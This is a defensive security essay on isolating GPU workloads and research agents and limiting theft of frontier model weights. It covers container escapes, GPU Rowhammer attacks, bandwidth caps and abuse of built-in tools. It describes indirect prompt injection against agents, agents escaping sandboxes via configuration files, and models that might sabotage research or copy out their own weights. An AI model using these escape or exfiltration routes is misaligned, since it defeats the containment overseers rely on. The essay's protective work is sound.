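A program uses the GPU through a driver, and on an ordinary Linux machine much of that driver runs inside the kernel with full privileges. This kernel code accepts many kinds of complicated requests from unprivileged programs, and a flaw in how it handles one of them could expose the host.

System-call filters are of limited use here because most driver requests go through the same system call, and the filter can't read the parts of a request stored in the program's memory. gVisor can read those parts. According to its *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), gVisor copies each request and sends its own version to the host's driver, but only if gVisor's developers have implemented that kind of request. As a result, the confined code can't use many of the driver's functions.

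NVIDIA's driver still handles the sandbox's GPU requests, however. When gVisor's developers planned this design, NVIDIA was publishing driver flaws in batches every three or four months, with too little detail to show how many the proxy could stop. Liu (2023) replied on gVisor's user forum that gVisor provides no hardware isolation beyond what NVIDIA's driver sets up. Google Cloud still warns that gVisor doesn't protect against every driver flaw, and tells customers not to let sandboxes take turns on one GPU.

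Researchers would probably notice few of these limits on a single machine. *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor* (Perot, 2023) shows an image-generation model and its PyTorch code running entirely inside the sandbox, and the gVisor project now describes GPU performance as near-native. Training across several machines is harder because gVisor doesn't support every GPU feature. One unsupported feature, according to Google Cloud, is RDMA, which lets machines exchange data directly between their memories.

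Virtual machines can use passthrough to avoid sharing the driver. The host gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which runs the driver in its own kernel, so a flaw in the driver doesn't directly expose the host. Google's managed microVMs don't support GPUs, but Kata Containers, the open-source software behind them, documents a passthrough set-up based on NVIDIA's reference design. Docker offers passthrough as an experimental feature and requires an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can access. The main drawback of passthrough is that a small experiment occupies an entire GPU, even if it needs only a tenth of one.

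Another approach is to move the driver out of the kernel. Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025) found that running the driver as a separate process slowed general GPU computing by as much as 48.2%. With CHERI, a processor design that can divide one program into isolated compartments, the average slowdown was 6% and the worst was 36.6%. This is promising, but few laboratories have CHERI processors.

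### Container escapes and GPU memory attacks

The software that connects containers to GPUs has also had serious flaws. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit uses the host's privileges to prepare a container before all the container's restrictions take effect. In 2024, Wiz found that a malicious container image could make the toolkit expose all the host's files, which an attacker could then use to take over the machine. At some cloud providers, this could compromise a cluster shared by several customers. The flaw also affected gVisor, and NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete.

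Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes another escape, found in 2025, that could let a malicious container become root on the host. The flaw was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* later reported a flaw in toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 that could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. As in 2024, an attacker could change something after the toolkit had checked it but before the toolkit used it.

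Containers alone are a weak barrier, so Wiz recommends at least one stronger one, such as a virtual machine. A laboratory can also build every container image itself and let researchers add only code and settings when a job starts. This should remove the starting point of the two attacks Wiz found, and researchers lose little time if the standard image contains the packages they use most.

Some attacks go through the GPU's memory chips instead. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this in *GPUBreach* to alter the GPU's page tables, which determine the memory each program can access. An ordinary GPU program could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory, including another program's language-model weights. It could also corrupt the driver's data on the host and become root,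 even with the IOMMU on.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with error correction turned off on an RTX A6000, a card common in workstations and available from cloud providers. Turning error correction on can slow the card by up to 10% and use 6% of its memory. That seemed a reasonable tradeoff until *GPUThor* (2026) achieved privilege escalation with error correction on.

The large GPUs that laboratories use for frontier training have HBM, a different type of memory. TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the researchers found no changed bits on HBM. It makes sense to run untrusted code on these GPUs rather than on older workstation cards, though a later attack could change that. Passthrough should also help, because the driver's data would belong to the virtual machine, and corrupting it would probably not give an attacker control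 of the host.

### Agents that run their own experiments

Research agents need sandboxes even more than people do, because they run code all night without anyone reading it. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, is mainly about coding agents on developers' computers, but most of it also applies to a research cluster.

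Its main concern is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a code repository. An agent that follows them could run harmful code with all the access of the person who started it. NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to approved destinations.
- Block writes outside the agent's working folder.
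- Block the agent from changing configuration files anywhere, including in that folder.

NVIDIA recommends that only the user edit an agent tool's configuration files, by hand. In many agent tools, these files can list commands to run at certain moments, and the tool often runs them outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit such a file may therefore be able to escape the sandbox without exploiting a flaw.

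NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the controls because the agent's own software can't monitor what happens after it starts another program. A list of approved commands therefore has the same weakness as a binary allowlist that includes Python.

The team also recommends running the whole agent tool, including its file editor and add-ons, in a virtual machine. NVIDIA's own agent sandbox, OpenShell, does not meet that standard by itself. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to give a sandboxed agent GPU access* (2026) describes a container with GPU access, Landlock restrictions and a network proxy. These layers are useful, but a container normally shares the host's kernel, so the laboratory should run the container inside a virtual machine.

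If an agent asks for something the rules neither allow nor forbid, NVIDIA would have a person approve each request separately, without saving the answer for next time. That works for a developer at a desk, but for an agent that starts 100 experiments overnight, it is simpler to refuse the request, log it and let the agent continue with other work. The researcher can add a missing dataset in the morning, though a few runs will be lost.

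The guidance assumes that an outsider has misled the agent. Thiergart and colleagues also consider models that might themselves try to sabotage research or copy their weights out. They treat this as a kind of insider threat, though their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to it. A sandbox helps in both cases because its restrictions apply whatever the reason for an action. But a capable agent could look for new flaws in its sandbox, whereas ordinary malware mostly uses flaws its author already knew. This is a good reason to run agents in virtual machines even where a laboratory considers containers enough for its researchers.

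### Network access, credentials and clean-up

An experiment should start with no network access. The administrator can then allow the internal services it needs, and a proxy can block all others. The sandbox should use only the laboratory's own servers to look up network names, because malicious code can hide data in those lookups.

Every permitted service gives an attacker another target. Google Cloud warns that sandboxed code could escape by exploiting a database or storage driver outside the sandbox. A package mirror should therefore let experiments download packages but never upload or change them.

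Cloud machines often have a metadata service, which tells programs about the machine and can sometimes supply credentials. Code in Google's gVisor sandboxes can't reach the machine's own metadata, but code in Google's microVMs can unless the administrator adds a network rule. Moving from gVisor to a microVM without checking for that rule could expose the metadata, even if the move closes another route of attack.

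NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task requires. Ideally, a separate service issues short-lived tokens when the agent needs them. If a researcher's cluster key is stored in an environment variable instead, malicious code could use it to start a new job with wider access, and the sandbox would not prevent this.

Old sandboxes also collect code, passwords and data from earlier projects. NVIDIA suggests either deleting the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as once a week. Deleting it each time is safer but means downloading packages and compiling GPU kernels again. A read-only image with the common packages avoids much of this work. Saved kernels should come from the trusted build system, not from the last experiment's cache.

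### A sandbox for a small-model experiment

Suppose an agent wants to compare two training methods on a 300-million-parameter model. Each run takes six hours on one GPU and uses no frontier weights. The laboratory could set up the sandbox as follows.

| Part | Setting | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A new microVM on a machine reserved for unreviewed experiments | The host and other experiments, if the virtualisation software has a flaw |
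| GPU | One whole GPU with HBM, passed through with the IOMMU on | Flaws in the GPU's hardware or firmware |
| Software | A read-only image from the laboratory's build system | Any malicious package already in the image |
| Files | Read-only training code and dataset, plus a 200 GB working folder | All the code and data that the experiment can read |
| Network | Downloads from the internal package mirror only | Flaws in the mirror, and data hidden in download requests |
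| Credentials | One token for the mirror, valid for seven hours | Misuse of the mirror until the token expires |
| Results | Test scores as plain numbers and a safetensors checkpoint | False scores, and data hidden among the weights |
| Clean-up | Delete the virtual machine and its disk, then reset the GPU | Changes that survive a reset |

The host should collect the results after the run, so the experiment never needs permission to write to shared storage. The agent's controlling software and configuration should stay outside the experiment's virtual machine, in another sandbox, where the experiment can't edit them.

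This would slow the work only slightly. Even if starting the virtual machine and its GPU took a minute, that would be less than 0.3% of a six-hour run. The agent would lose more time if it needed a package that the mirror didn't have, or had to wait for a whole GPU to become free.

The training code is probably the most valuable thing left inside. A malicious package could hide a copy of it in the checkpoint, which would be about 600 MB at two bytes per parameter, far larger than most codebases. If the researcher needs only the comparison between the two methods, the host can keep the test scores and delete the checkpoint.

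## Limiting what leaves when arbitrary code must read the weights

A sandbox works well for small-model experiments because the sandbox holds nothing as valuable as frontier weights. But some research, such as interpretability, requires running unreviewed code on the same machine as frontier weights. No sandbox can keep this code away from the weights, so the laboratory has to limit how much data the code can send out.

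### Three interfaces to the weights

At SL3, RAND recommends barring even authorised staff from reading the weight files directly, because anyone who can read a file can easily copy it. Staff would have to use one of three interfaces, although a security team could reject any it considered too weak or add its own.

The most restrictive option is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed and found hard to abuse. A service for ordinary users can work this way, accepting text and returning only the model's output tokens or its scores for possible next tokens. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions for trusted researchers. One accepts embeddings, the numbers that represent the input text, and returns the results of the model's final layer. The other accepts gradients, which indicate how those results should change to reduce the error, and returns the matching gradients for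 the input. Researchers could use these functions to train small components attached to the model, but they couldn't inspect the model's intermediate layers.

An approved function can still return a lot of data. If the final layer produces 16,384 two-byte values for each token, a function that returns them all outputs about 66 MB for a 2,000-token text.

An output-limited server lets researchers run any code they like. It has one connection that only accepts code and data and another that returns results at a restricted rate. RAND gives 400 KB an hour as an example rate and suggests keeping each year's total output below 1% of the size of the weights.

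RAND's remaining option is an isolated computer or network in a guarded room, where researchers can run any code and look at as much output as they want. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive and harder to scale. This option relies on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper. Printing 250 GB of data at 3,000 characters a page would take more than 80 million pages. A hidden camera or memory card would be far more useful to a thief, and RAND thinks it may become harder to be sure that nobody is carrying one.

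As RAND warned, popular debugging and interpretability tools don't work with any of these interfaces in their current form. A laboratory may not have to replace them, though, because it could run the same tools on the output-limited server or in the isolated room, where reading the weights doesn't let the user take them away.

### What RAND's example limits allow

RAND's two numerical examples differ greatly in the protection they give. At 400 KB an hour, a server running nonstop can send out about 3.5 GB a year. That is 0.35% of a 1 TB model, so copying the whole model would take about 285 years. (RAND also describes this rate as about 100 bits per second, which is probably a slip, since 400 KB an hour is about 111 bytes, or 890 bits, per second.)

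RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. A single account could then take out 12 GB a year, more than 1% of a 1 TB model, and all 50 together could take out 600 GB. If the 100 people whom RAND would allow to use such a server all had the same quota, they could take out 1.2 TB a year, more than the whole model.

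RAND argues that even if researchers used their full quotas for theft, copying the model would take so long that the attempt would be less feasible or useful. The argument is convincing for one dishonest researcher, who would need 83 years, but much less so for an attacker who controls the server and can use everyone's quota.

The laboratory can solve this by capping the server's total output. Under the 1% rule, 50 researchers would share 10 GB a year, or about 17 MB a month each. Individual quotas would then only divide that allowance, and the cap would still hold if an attacker created more accounts.

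### Planning for a smaller copy

These times assume that the thief wants an exact copy, but RAND recommends planning for a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. If the 1 TB model stores 16 bits per weight, the compressed copy is 250 GB. Copying it would take about 71 years at 400 KB an hour, but only five months with the 50 quotas.

A thief may not need all the weights. Many models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the model process each token. RAND thinks a portion of such a model, for example a quarter, might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises laboratories to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the model's size in memory, and preferably less.

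| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour | Time with 50 quotas of 1 GB a month | Cap that allows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1,000 GB | 285 years | 20 months | 1,142 KB an hour |
| 4-bit copy | 250 GB | 71 years | 5 months | 285 KB an hour |
| Copy ten times smaller than the original | 100 GB | 29 years | 2 months | 114 KB an hour |
| 4-bit copy of a quarter of the model | 62.5 GB | 18 years | 5 to 6 weeks | 71 KB an hour |

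If the laboratory assumes a tenfold reduction, RAND's example of 400 KB an hour is about three and a half times too high for RAND's own 1% rule. That rate would still delay the thief for 29 years, by which time the model would probably be worthless, whereas the 50 quotas would delay the thief for only two months.

More recent research supports a large safety margin. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) notes that most earlier work on compression aimed to make models run efficiently, and reduced their size by up to four times with little loss of quality. A thief, however, could probably accept a copy that takes days to unpack. The study found that compression designed for theft can significantly shorten copying time and make an attack more likely to succeed. If someone shrank the 1 TB model to 25 GB, RAND's hourly limit would still delay them for seven years, but the 50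 quotas would delay them for only about two weeks. A laboratory could measure this risk by compressing its own model as far as possible and testing which dangerous capabilities survive.

### Working under a tight cap

If 20 interpretability researchers share a cap of 114 KB an hour, each can take out about 137 KB a day. That is enough for more than 20,000 words of plain text or many tables of averages, but perhaps only one or two graphs saved as images.

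A careless print command inside a loop could use up the allowance in seconds. RAND expects laboratories to need better tools for sending results efficiently and preventing such accidents. A simple tool would keep each result on the server, show the researcher its size, and send it only after they confirm.

Remote desktops are a bigger problem. If a researcher views the server's screen from another building, the picture is outgoing data, and malicious code could hide weights in it. Even a 1-megabit-per-second video stream would send out 3.6 GB in an eight-hour day, more than RAND's hourly limit allows in a year. Remote users would therefore need a slow, text-only connection. Researchers who depend on interactive graphics would have to work in the isolated room, where the screen can connect directly to the machine.

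The cap also has to count all outgoing traffic, including the acknowledgements that ordinary network connections send when data arrives. A large upload to the server therefore uses some of the outgoing allowance. Sending the data over a one-way link, or delivering it on a disk under supervision, would avoid this.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

RAND's limits are meant to make theft too slow to be useful even if nobody notices it. The controls Anthropic introduced in 2025 were meant to slow an attacker enough for the security team to notice and block the transfer, and a limit of this kind can be much looser. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy 1 TB in about 13 minutes. A limit of 100 megabits per second would increase that to 22 hours, or under six hours for a 4-bit copy. The security team would have a reasonable chance of responding in that time, provided someone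 was watching and the alarm worked.

Anthropic called this control experimental, whereas many of its other measures followed established practice. To introduce it, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. It also thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as preparation for that.

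Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 described the effect in similar terms. Like the 2025 standard, it excluded capable state attackers and "sophisticated insiders". It defined these insiders as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. That definition would cover most researchers who run their own code on a frontier model, so Anthropic's controls are weak evidence that such work is safe from a dishonest researcher.

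Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers weight security. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), bandwidth limits were still among ten listed controls. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six, so an outside reader can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have important exceptions.

According to the summary, Anthropic expects the task to get harder for two reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and every new site that holds the weights presumably needs its own limit. Weight theft may also become more attractive as Anthropic closes off easier ways to misuse its models.

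### Physical limits in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the limit in hardware at the boundary of each weight enclave. A device that can physically send only so much data an hour would keep working after an attacker had taken over everything behind it, whereas software on the server could contain a flaw or an administrator could change its settings. Their draft would have each laboratory choose its own limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

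The draft also suggests ways to use less of the allowance. Programs that need a lot of data from the model can run inside the enclave, so their traffic doesn't cross the boundary. Other programs can combine results or remove a model's written reasoning before sending its answer. Monitoring would continue, including checks for steganography (hiding data inside something that looks ordinary).

Larger transfers have to go out on encrypted disks, and this exception needs strict rules because one disk could hold the whole model. RAND would require several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, to approve each copy, and would let no more than 20 people make copies.

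Training one model at several sites would be particularly difficult, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. For reinforcement learning, Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could carry the updates between sites on disks once a day, but they don't know whether this would be practical.

### Services with large outputs

The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 heatedly debated output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The answer probably depends on the system, since a cap that suits 20 researchers would shut down a public chat service.

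Suppose a popular service sends its users 1 TB of text a day. An attacker who took over all this traffic could copy a 1 TB model in a day, but users would stop getting answers and someone would notice. If the attacker used only 1% of the traffic, a full copy would take 100 days and a 4-bit copy 25 days. The service also needs spare capacity for busy periods, and an attacker could use this capacity at quiet times without delaying anyone's answers.

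According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the main attraction of output limits is that they work whatever method a thief uses. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. The paper accepts that a strict limit can harm legitimate users, but a laboratory that compresses its text could lower the limit without sending users less of it. This helps because natural language compresses extremely well, while weights are generally harder to compress.

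The paper also proposes stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable would send out no full text. A weaker model outside would send it questions, receive very short answers and use them to write the reply. If ten yes-or-no answers (ten bits) were enough for one reply, a limit of 400 KB an hour would allow 320,000 replies an hour. The weaker model might write a worse reply than the stronger one would, so this seems best suited to models too dangerous to serve in the usual way.

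Another response is to check whether the text really came from the model. A language model generates text by a well-defined process, so if an attacker changes words to hide data, the text will differ from what the model would have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a trusted checker that can estimate how likely each token was, allowing for small variations between runs of the same model. The paper derives strong bounds on how much data an attacker could hide from this checker.

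This could be very useful for a public service, but it doesn't help with a researcher's own code. An unreviewed program can legitimately produce almost any output, so the checker has nothing to compare it with. The output-limited server should therefore have its own connection and tight cap. If it shared the public service's connection, malicious research code could use the service's much larger allowance.

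### Small secrets and sabotage

Algorithmic secrets are small enough to get through any practical limit, and an encryption key is smaller still. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, which would take less than a third of a second to send at 400 KB an hour. An attacker who had already copied an encrypted backup of the weights would need only that key to decrypt it. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping such keys in a protected part of the accelerator that the host computer can't read.

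An attacker could also collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. According to the summary of its August report, Anthropic considers roughly 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful attack if they also produce a real improvement in certain high-risk abilities. At an assumed 20 KB each, 10,000 transcripts would total 200 MB, which is a fifth of one researcher's monthly quota in RAND's example, or about three weeks of output at 400 KB an hour. The imitation would probably be weaker than the original, but an output limit alone wouldn't prevent it.

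A limit on outgoing data also does not stop sabotage, so the server should have a separate, read-only copy of the weights that never returns to training or public use.

### Checking results before release

Health researchers already work under similar restrictions in trusted research environments, which are secure systems where approved researchers can analyse sensitive personal data without taking it away. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) describes how these environments work in Britain. Researchers usually connect from their own computers, but they have no internet access inside the environment and can't copy and paste from it. They receive only the data they need for their question, with direct identifiers replaced. Normally they can take out only summaries, such as a graph or a trend, and staff check these by hand and with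 software before releasing them.

These checks focus on content because leaking even one patient's record can do harm. A few kilobytes of model weights, however, are probably useless to a thief, so the total volume matters most. RAND considers it unclear whether even 1% of a model's weights would be useful, but warns that this could change. An AI laboratory would benefit from both human review and a volume cap. A reviewer might notice a page of secret training code that the cap would let through, and the cap would still limit how much leaves if the reviewer missed something.

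DARE UK also found that the usual checks don't work well on trained models. Even a simple model is usually too big to view easily, and nobody can tell by looking whether it reveals personal data. Outsiders may also be able to recover some training data by attacking the model after its release. DARE UK recommends that staff withhold some data from the researchers, test the model on it, and run simulated attacks before releasing the model. This requires staff with machine learning expertise, and DARE UK suggests charging projects for the extra work.

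Someone checking results from a frontier model would struggle to spot weights hidden in a large file of activations, because they would look like any other numbers. Allowing only simple formats would help. A table of 1,000 values at full precision takes up about 8 KB, and malicious code could use nearly all of that space to hide data. Rounded to three digits, the same table can carry only about 1.25 KB. If researchers need a graph, they can export the rounded values and draw it outside the server, so no image has to leave.

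If 20 researchers each requested five releases a day and each check took 10 minutes, the checks would take nearly 17 hours a day, slightly more than two full-time reviewers could manage. The waiting would probably bother researchers more than the extra salary costs would. DARE UK recommends discussing the risks with researchers when they apply to start a project. An AI laboratory could also agree with them then on which tables the project will produce. Software could release those tables automatically within the cap, leaving reviewers to check only unexpected or unusually large results.

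## Restricting legitimate tools that attackers can reuse

An output limit slows down an attacker who is already inside. The attacker must also find, read and package the weights, but most research machines have approved programs that can do all of this. For example, an attacker could use a debugger to read the memory of the program that serves the model, then send the data out with the cluster's own storage client.

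This technique is called living off the land. An allowlist permits it by design, because the debugger is a genuine file that somebody approved for a good reason.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies warn in *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024) that a tool's valid signature or familiar hash can mislead defenders into thinking it is safe for every user. The agencies still recommend allowlisting, because it stops intruders from adding their own programs and leaves fewer tools to monitor.

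### How often attackers use built-in tools

The guidance draws partly on the intrusions of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. Industrial Cyber's *Global security partners issue cybersecurity advisory on state-sponsored Chinese hacker group* reports that CISA and its partners called living off the land a "hallmark" of the group's attacks on critical infrastructure. The guidance describes how state-sponsored attackers used two Windows administration tools to copy the database that holds a network's password hashes, which can give an attacker control of the whole network. One of the tools accepts abbreviated commands, so a detection rule that looks for the full command would miss the short version.

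The agencies also drew on their own incident investigations and on red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. CISA found that its red teams could take over a whole network while spending little or nothing on tools, and that defenders rarely noticed. Many of the organisations had no record of normal activity to compare with the attack.

The guidance doesn't estimate how common these attacks are. Security companies publish percentages, but they count different things. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) counts cases the company's staff investigated, Bitdefender's *2025 Cybersecurity Assessment* (2025) counts incidents the company's security product recorded, and CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) counts detections.

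| Source | What it counted | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025 | Attackers used Windows' remote desktop inside the network in 66% | 84% of the cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees |
| Bitdefender | 700,000 incidents | 84% of high-severity incidents involved built-in tools | The result depends on how the product groups events and rates severity |
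| CrowdStrike | Detections in 2025 | 82% involved no malware, up from 51% in 2020 | Some may have involved only a stolen password |

The Sophos figure is probably the most reliable because investigators examined each case and left out those with unclear data. It covers only one tool, so the share of cases involving any built-in tool must be at least as high. Bitdefender's sample is much larger, but the company did the research mainly to develop its own products, according to KBI.Media's *How Analysing 700,000 Security Incidents Helped Our Understanding*. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that both spies and criminals abuse legitimate tools to avoid detection.

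Most of this evidence comes from Windows. The joint guidance also reports the technique mainly on Windows, because so many companies use Windows. These percentages therefore don't measure how often an attacker would use it on a Linux training cluster. But such a cluster usually has more powerful tools than an office computer, so an attacker would have little reason to bring others.

Python was one of the attack tools that Sophos saw most often, because attackers need it to run Impacket, a set of Python programs for working with Windows networks. Attackers' use of Impacket rose by 83% in a year. Sophos recommends blocking Python wherever an organisation doesn't need it, at least on computers not used for software development. An AI laboratory can follow this advice only on computers that aren't used for research.

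### What a machine learning host offers an intruder

Two public catalogues, both recommended by CISA, can help defenders find tools on their machines that attackers could reuse. LOLBAS covers Windows, and GTFOBins covers Linux and other Unix systems.

GTFOBins is the more useful one for a training cluster. It describes itself as a list of programs that can bypass local security restrictions on misconfigured systems. A listed program isn't necessarily flawed, and may be dangerous only because of how the system is configured, for example if an administrator lets ordinary users run it with full privileges.

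LOLBAS accepts only files signed by Microsoft, and generally only those that can do something "unexpected". A storage client that uploads files is doing what its makers intended, so it wouldn't qualify, even though it could be the easiest way to steal weights. Pentera's *The LOL Isn't So Funny When It Bites You in the BAS* notes that attackers could also use programs from companies other than Microsoft, such as the Python editor PyCharm.

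A laboratory could have its build system compare the programs in each machine image with GTFOBins and report any matches. Engineers would then need to add entries for research tools that the catalogue doesn't cover. The table groups the tools by the work they support.

| Tools | Legitimate work that needs them | What an intruder could gain | Where to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters, such as Python, Bash and Perl | Training, serving and start-up scripts | Almost anything the user's account can do | Wherever no approved job needs them |
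| Compilers | Building packages and GPU kernels | New libraries, if the allowlist doesn't check them | Machines that receive ready-made kernels |
| Debuggers and profilers | Finding crashes, stuck jobs and slow code | The contents of another program's memory, including weights | Machines that serve models |
| File-transfer and cloud tools | Moving datasets and checkpoints | A way to copy data elsewhere | Machines where a separate service delivers the data |
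| Container clients | Starting and inspecting software environments | The host's files, if the client can attach them | Inside the containers that run jobs |
| Job-scheduler clients | Submitting and cancelling jobs | Code running on other machines | Inside jobs that never need to start others |
| Management agents | Updates, settings and security monitoring | Commands on every machine at once | Rarely possible, so restrict who controls them |

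Management agents are easy to overlook because some of them are security products. CISA warns that such tools need high privileges and can often run commands on every machine in a network. An intruder who took over the management server could reach the weight enclave without using a researcher's account.

### Four ways to restrict a tool

Leaving a tool out of the machine's image is the most reliable option, because nobody has to write rules for it or check its logs. CISA recommends uninstalling any software a machine doesn't need, choosing a small set of administration tools, and blocking the rest or raising an alert when they are used. The main drawback is that an engineer may not have the tool they need during a fault.

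Removing tools achieves much less if Python stays unrestricted. Python's standard library can copy files, open network connections and start other programs, so a machine with Python but no file-transfer client can still send files. A laboratory should therefore remove tools first from machines where Python runs only approved scripts. On other machines, network rules will probably do more than removing tools to stop a theft.

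An administrator can allow a tool only for the people who need it. CISA's red teams often found powerful tools open to every user. They also found that PsExec, a Microsoft tool that runs commands on other machines, had overly broad exceptions because administrators used it so often. On Linux, file permissions can limit a debugger to a small group. SELinux and AppArmor, which control what each program may do, can also restrict which programs may start the debugger.

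A rule based on the parent program is only as precise as the administrator's description of that parent. If the rule lets Python start the compiler, every Python script can start it, including a malicious one. To prevent this, the approved training program needs its own identity, separate from other programs that use the same interpreter. Setting this up takes some work but should rarely delay researchers afterwards.

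Blocking particular versions of a tool is useful when its maker has fixed a flaw. For example, Microsoft recommends blocking old versions of BGInfo, which displays system information on the desktop, because the latest version fixed a flaw that attackers could use to bypass application control. But blocking versions doesn't help when the danger is the tool's normal function, as with a file-transfer client, because every version can transfer files.

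Administrators can also leave a tool available and watch for unusual use. This takes up the least of researchers' time, but someone first has to establish what is normal. CISA suggests recording who runs each tool, which options they use and which parent program starts it, and keeping the logs on a separate system. For example, a text editor that starts a network tool would be worth investigating.

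Monitoring the use of a tool such as a compiler works best on the machines where the tool is also easiest to remove. A machine that serves a model with ready-made kernels should never start a compiler, so a single launch would justify an investigation. But if jobs on a research cluster started a compiler 50,000 times a day, a rule that wrongly flagged 0.1% of launches would produce 50 false alarms daily, and staff might soon stop taking them seriously. Monitoring is still useful on machines where the compiler has been removed, because it can reveal that an update has put it back.

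CISA accepts that no method can fully prevent or detect living off the land, and recommends combining several. In a weight enclave, it makes sense to remove any tools the approved programs don't need, restrict the remaining tools to named users and programs, and log every use.

### Microsoft's block list

Microsoft publishes a list of legitimate Windows programs that it recommends blocking. According to BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022), Microsoft compiled the list with outside security researchers. Australian government controls require its use at the upper two of three maturity levels, according to Microsoft's guide to those controls. A laboratory can apply the list to its Windows laptops and benefit from that research with little effort.

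The list can't be complete because people keep finding new uses for old programs. Pentera (2023) searched for more LOLBAS entries and found 12. IT-Online reports that attackers used 187 different Microsoft tools in fewer than 200 cases that Sophos handled in the first half of 2024. A public list also can't include a helper program that a laboratory wrote for itself, and Microsoft's list doesn't protect a Linux cluster.

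Attackers also reuse AI tools. Mandiant investigated malware that used an AI command-line tool already on the victim's machine to find and steal access tokens. CrowdStrike reports that attackers exploited legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations. Many machines at an AI laboratory probably have a coding agent, which an intruder could use instead of learning how the cluster works. An image for a program that reads model weights should exclude the agent and its saved credentials.

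Mistakes in the rules can also leave gaps. Varonis' *Copy-Paste Pitfalls* (2025) found a wrong maximum version number in Microsoft's suggested AppLocker block list, which left a possible bypass on any system using a copy of the list.

Some deny rules also identify a program by the name or version recorded inside its file, which an attacker can edit so that the rule no longer matches. The edit changes the file's hash and breaks its signature, so a strict allowlist would reject the altered copy. A block list is therefore useful to block specific programs that an allowlist would otherwise permit, but it can't replace the allowlist.

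### How far Apple went with Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-documented example of an AI service that runs with almost no general-purpose tools. It handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or other Apple device can run. Apple designed it to protect users' data, even from its own staff, but many of the same restrictions would make model weights harder to steal.

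Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that conventional cloud services give administrators powerful access during an outage. An administrator could accidentally copy private data while making a backup, and criminals often try to steal administrators' credentials to gain this access. Apple therefore left out remote shells, interactive debuggers and the tools that debugging requires. Staff can't add them to a running machine, even in an emergency.

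The servers run a reduced version of Apple's operating systems and machine learning software that Apple wrote for this service. Each server runs only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that server. A separate security processor loads the list, which nobody can change while the server is running. The servers also block JIT compilation, so an attacker can't use a compiler to create new code.

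Apple also removed general-purpose logging. Only logs and measurements that it has defined and reviewed in advance can leave a server. This stops an intruder from writing secret data to a log and waiting for the monitoring system to collect it, which an ordinary minimal image might still allow.

Outsiders can check some of this. Apple publishes the software for every production release, and its devices send requests only to servers that can prove they are running a published version. Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding the most serious attacks, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. In *PCC* (2024), the outside security company Trail of Bits called the design "far better than many other existing designs", though not without flaws. Ernst & Young later examined Apple's statements about its controls, but only for the system that prepares servers for use,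 according to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026).

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the ban on privileged access to running servers still applies, but Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. The expansion suggests that a laboratory could adopt much of this approach without designing its own chips. The announcement doesn't explain how Apple controls GPU kernels on NVIDIA hardware, so it is weaker evidence on that point.

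### Why a training cluster can't copy the design

Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), of Google, describe the new system as "a serving platform", and several of its restrictions depend on that. A serving program repeats the same kind of calculation for each request. It changes only when engineers release a new version, so Apple can test each version and prepare all its code in advance.

A ban like Apple's on new code at run time would stop any training job that compiles kernels as it runs. Engineers could compile the kernels in advance for a long, stable run, but that would be impractical for a researcher who changes the model several times a day.

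Apple's servers also delete the data from each request after answering it. A training program, however, has to preserve its progress for weeks. It must save checkpoints, reload them after a failure and exchange updates with other machines, so it needs storage and network connections that a server answering separate requests doesn't need.

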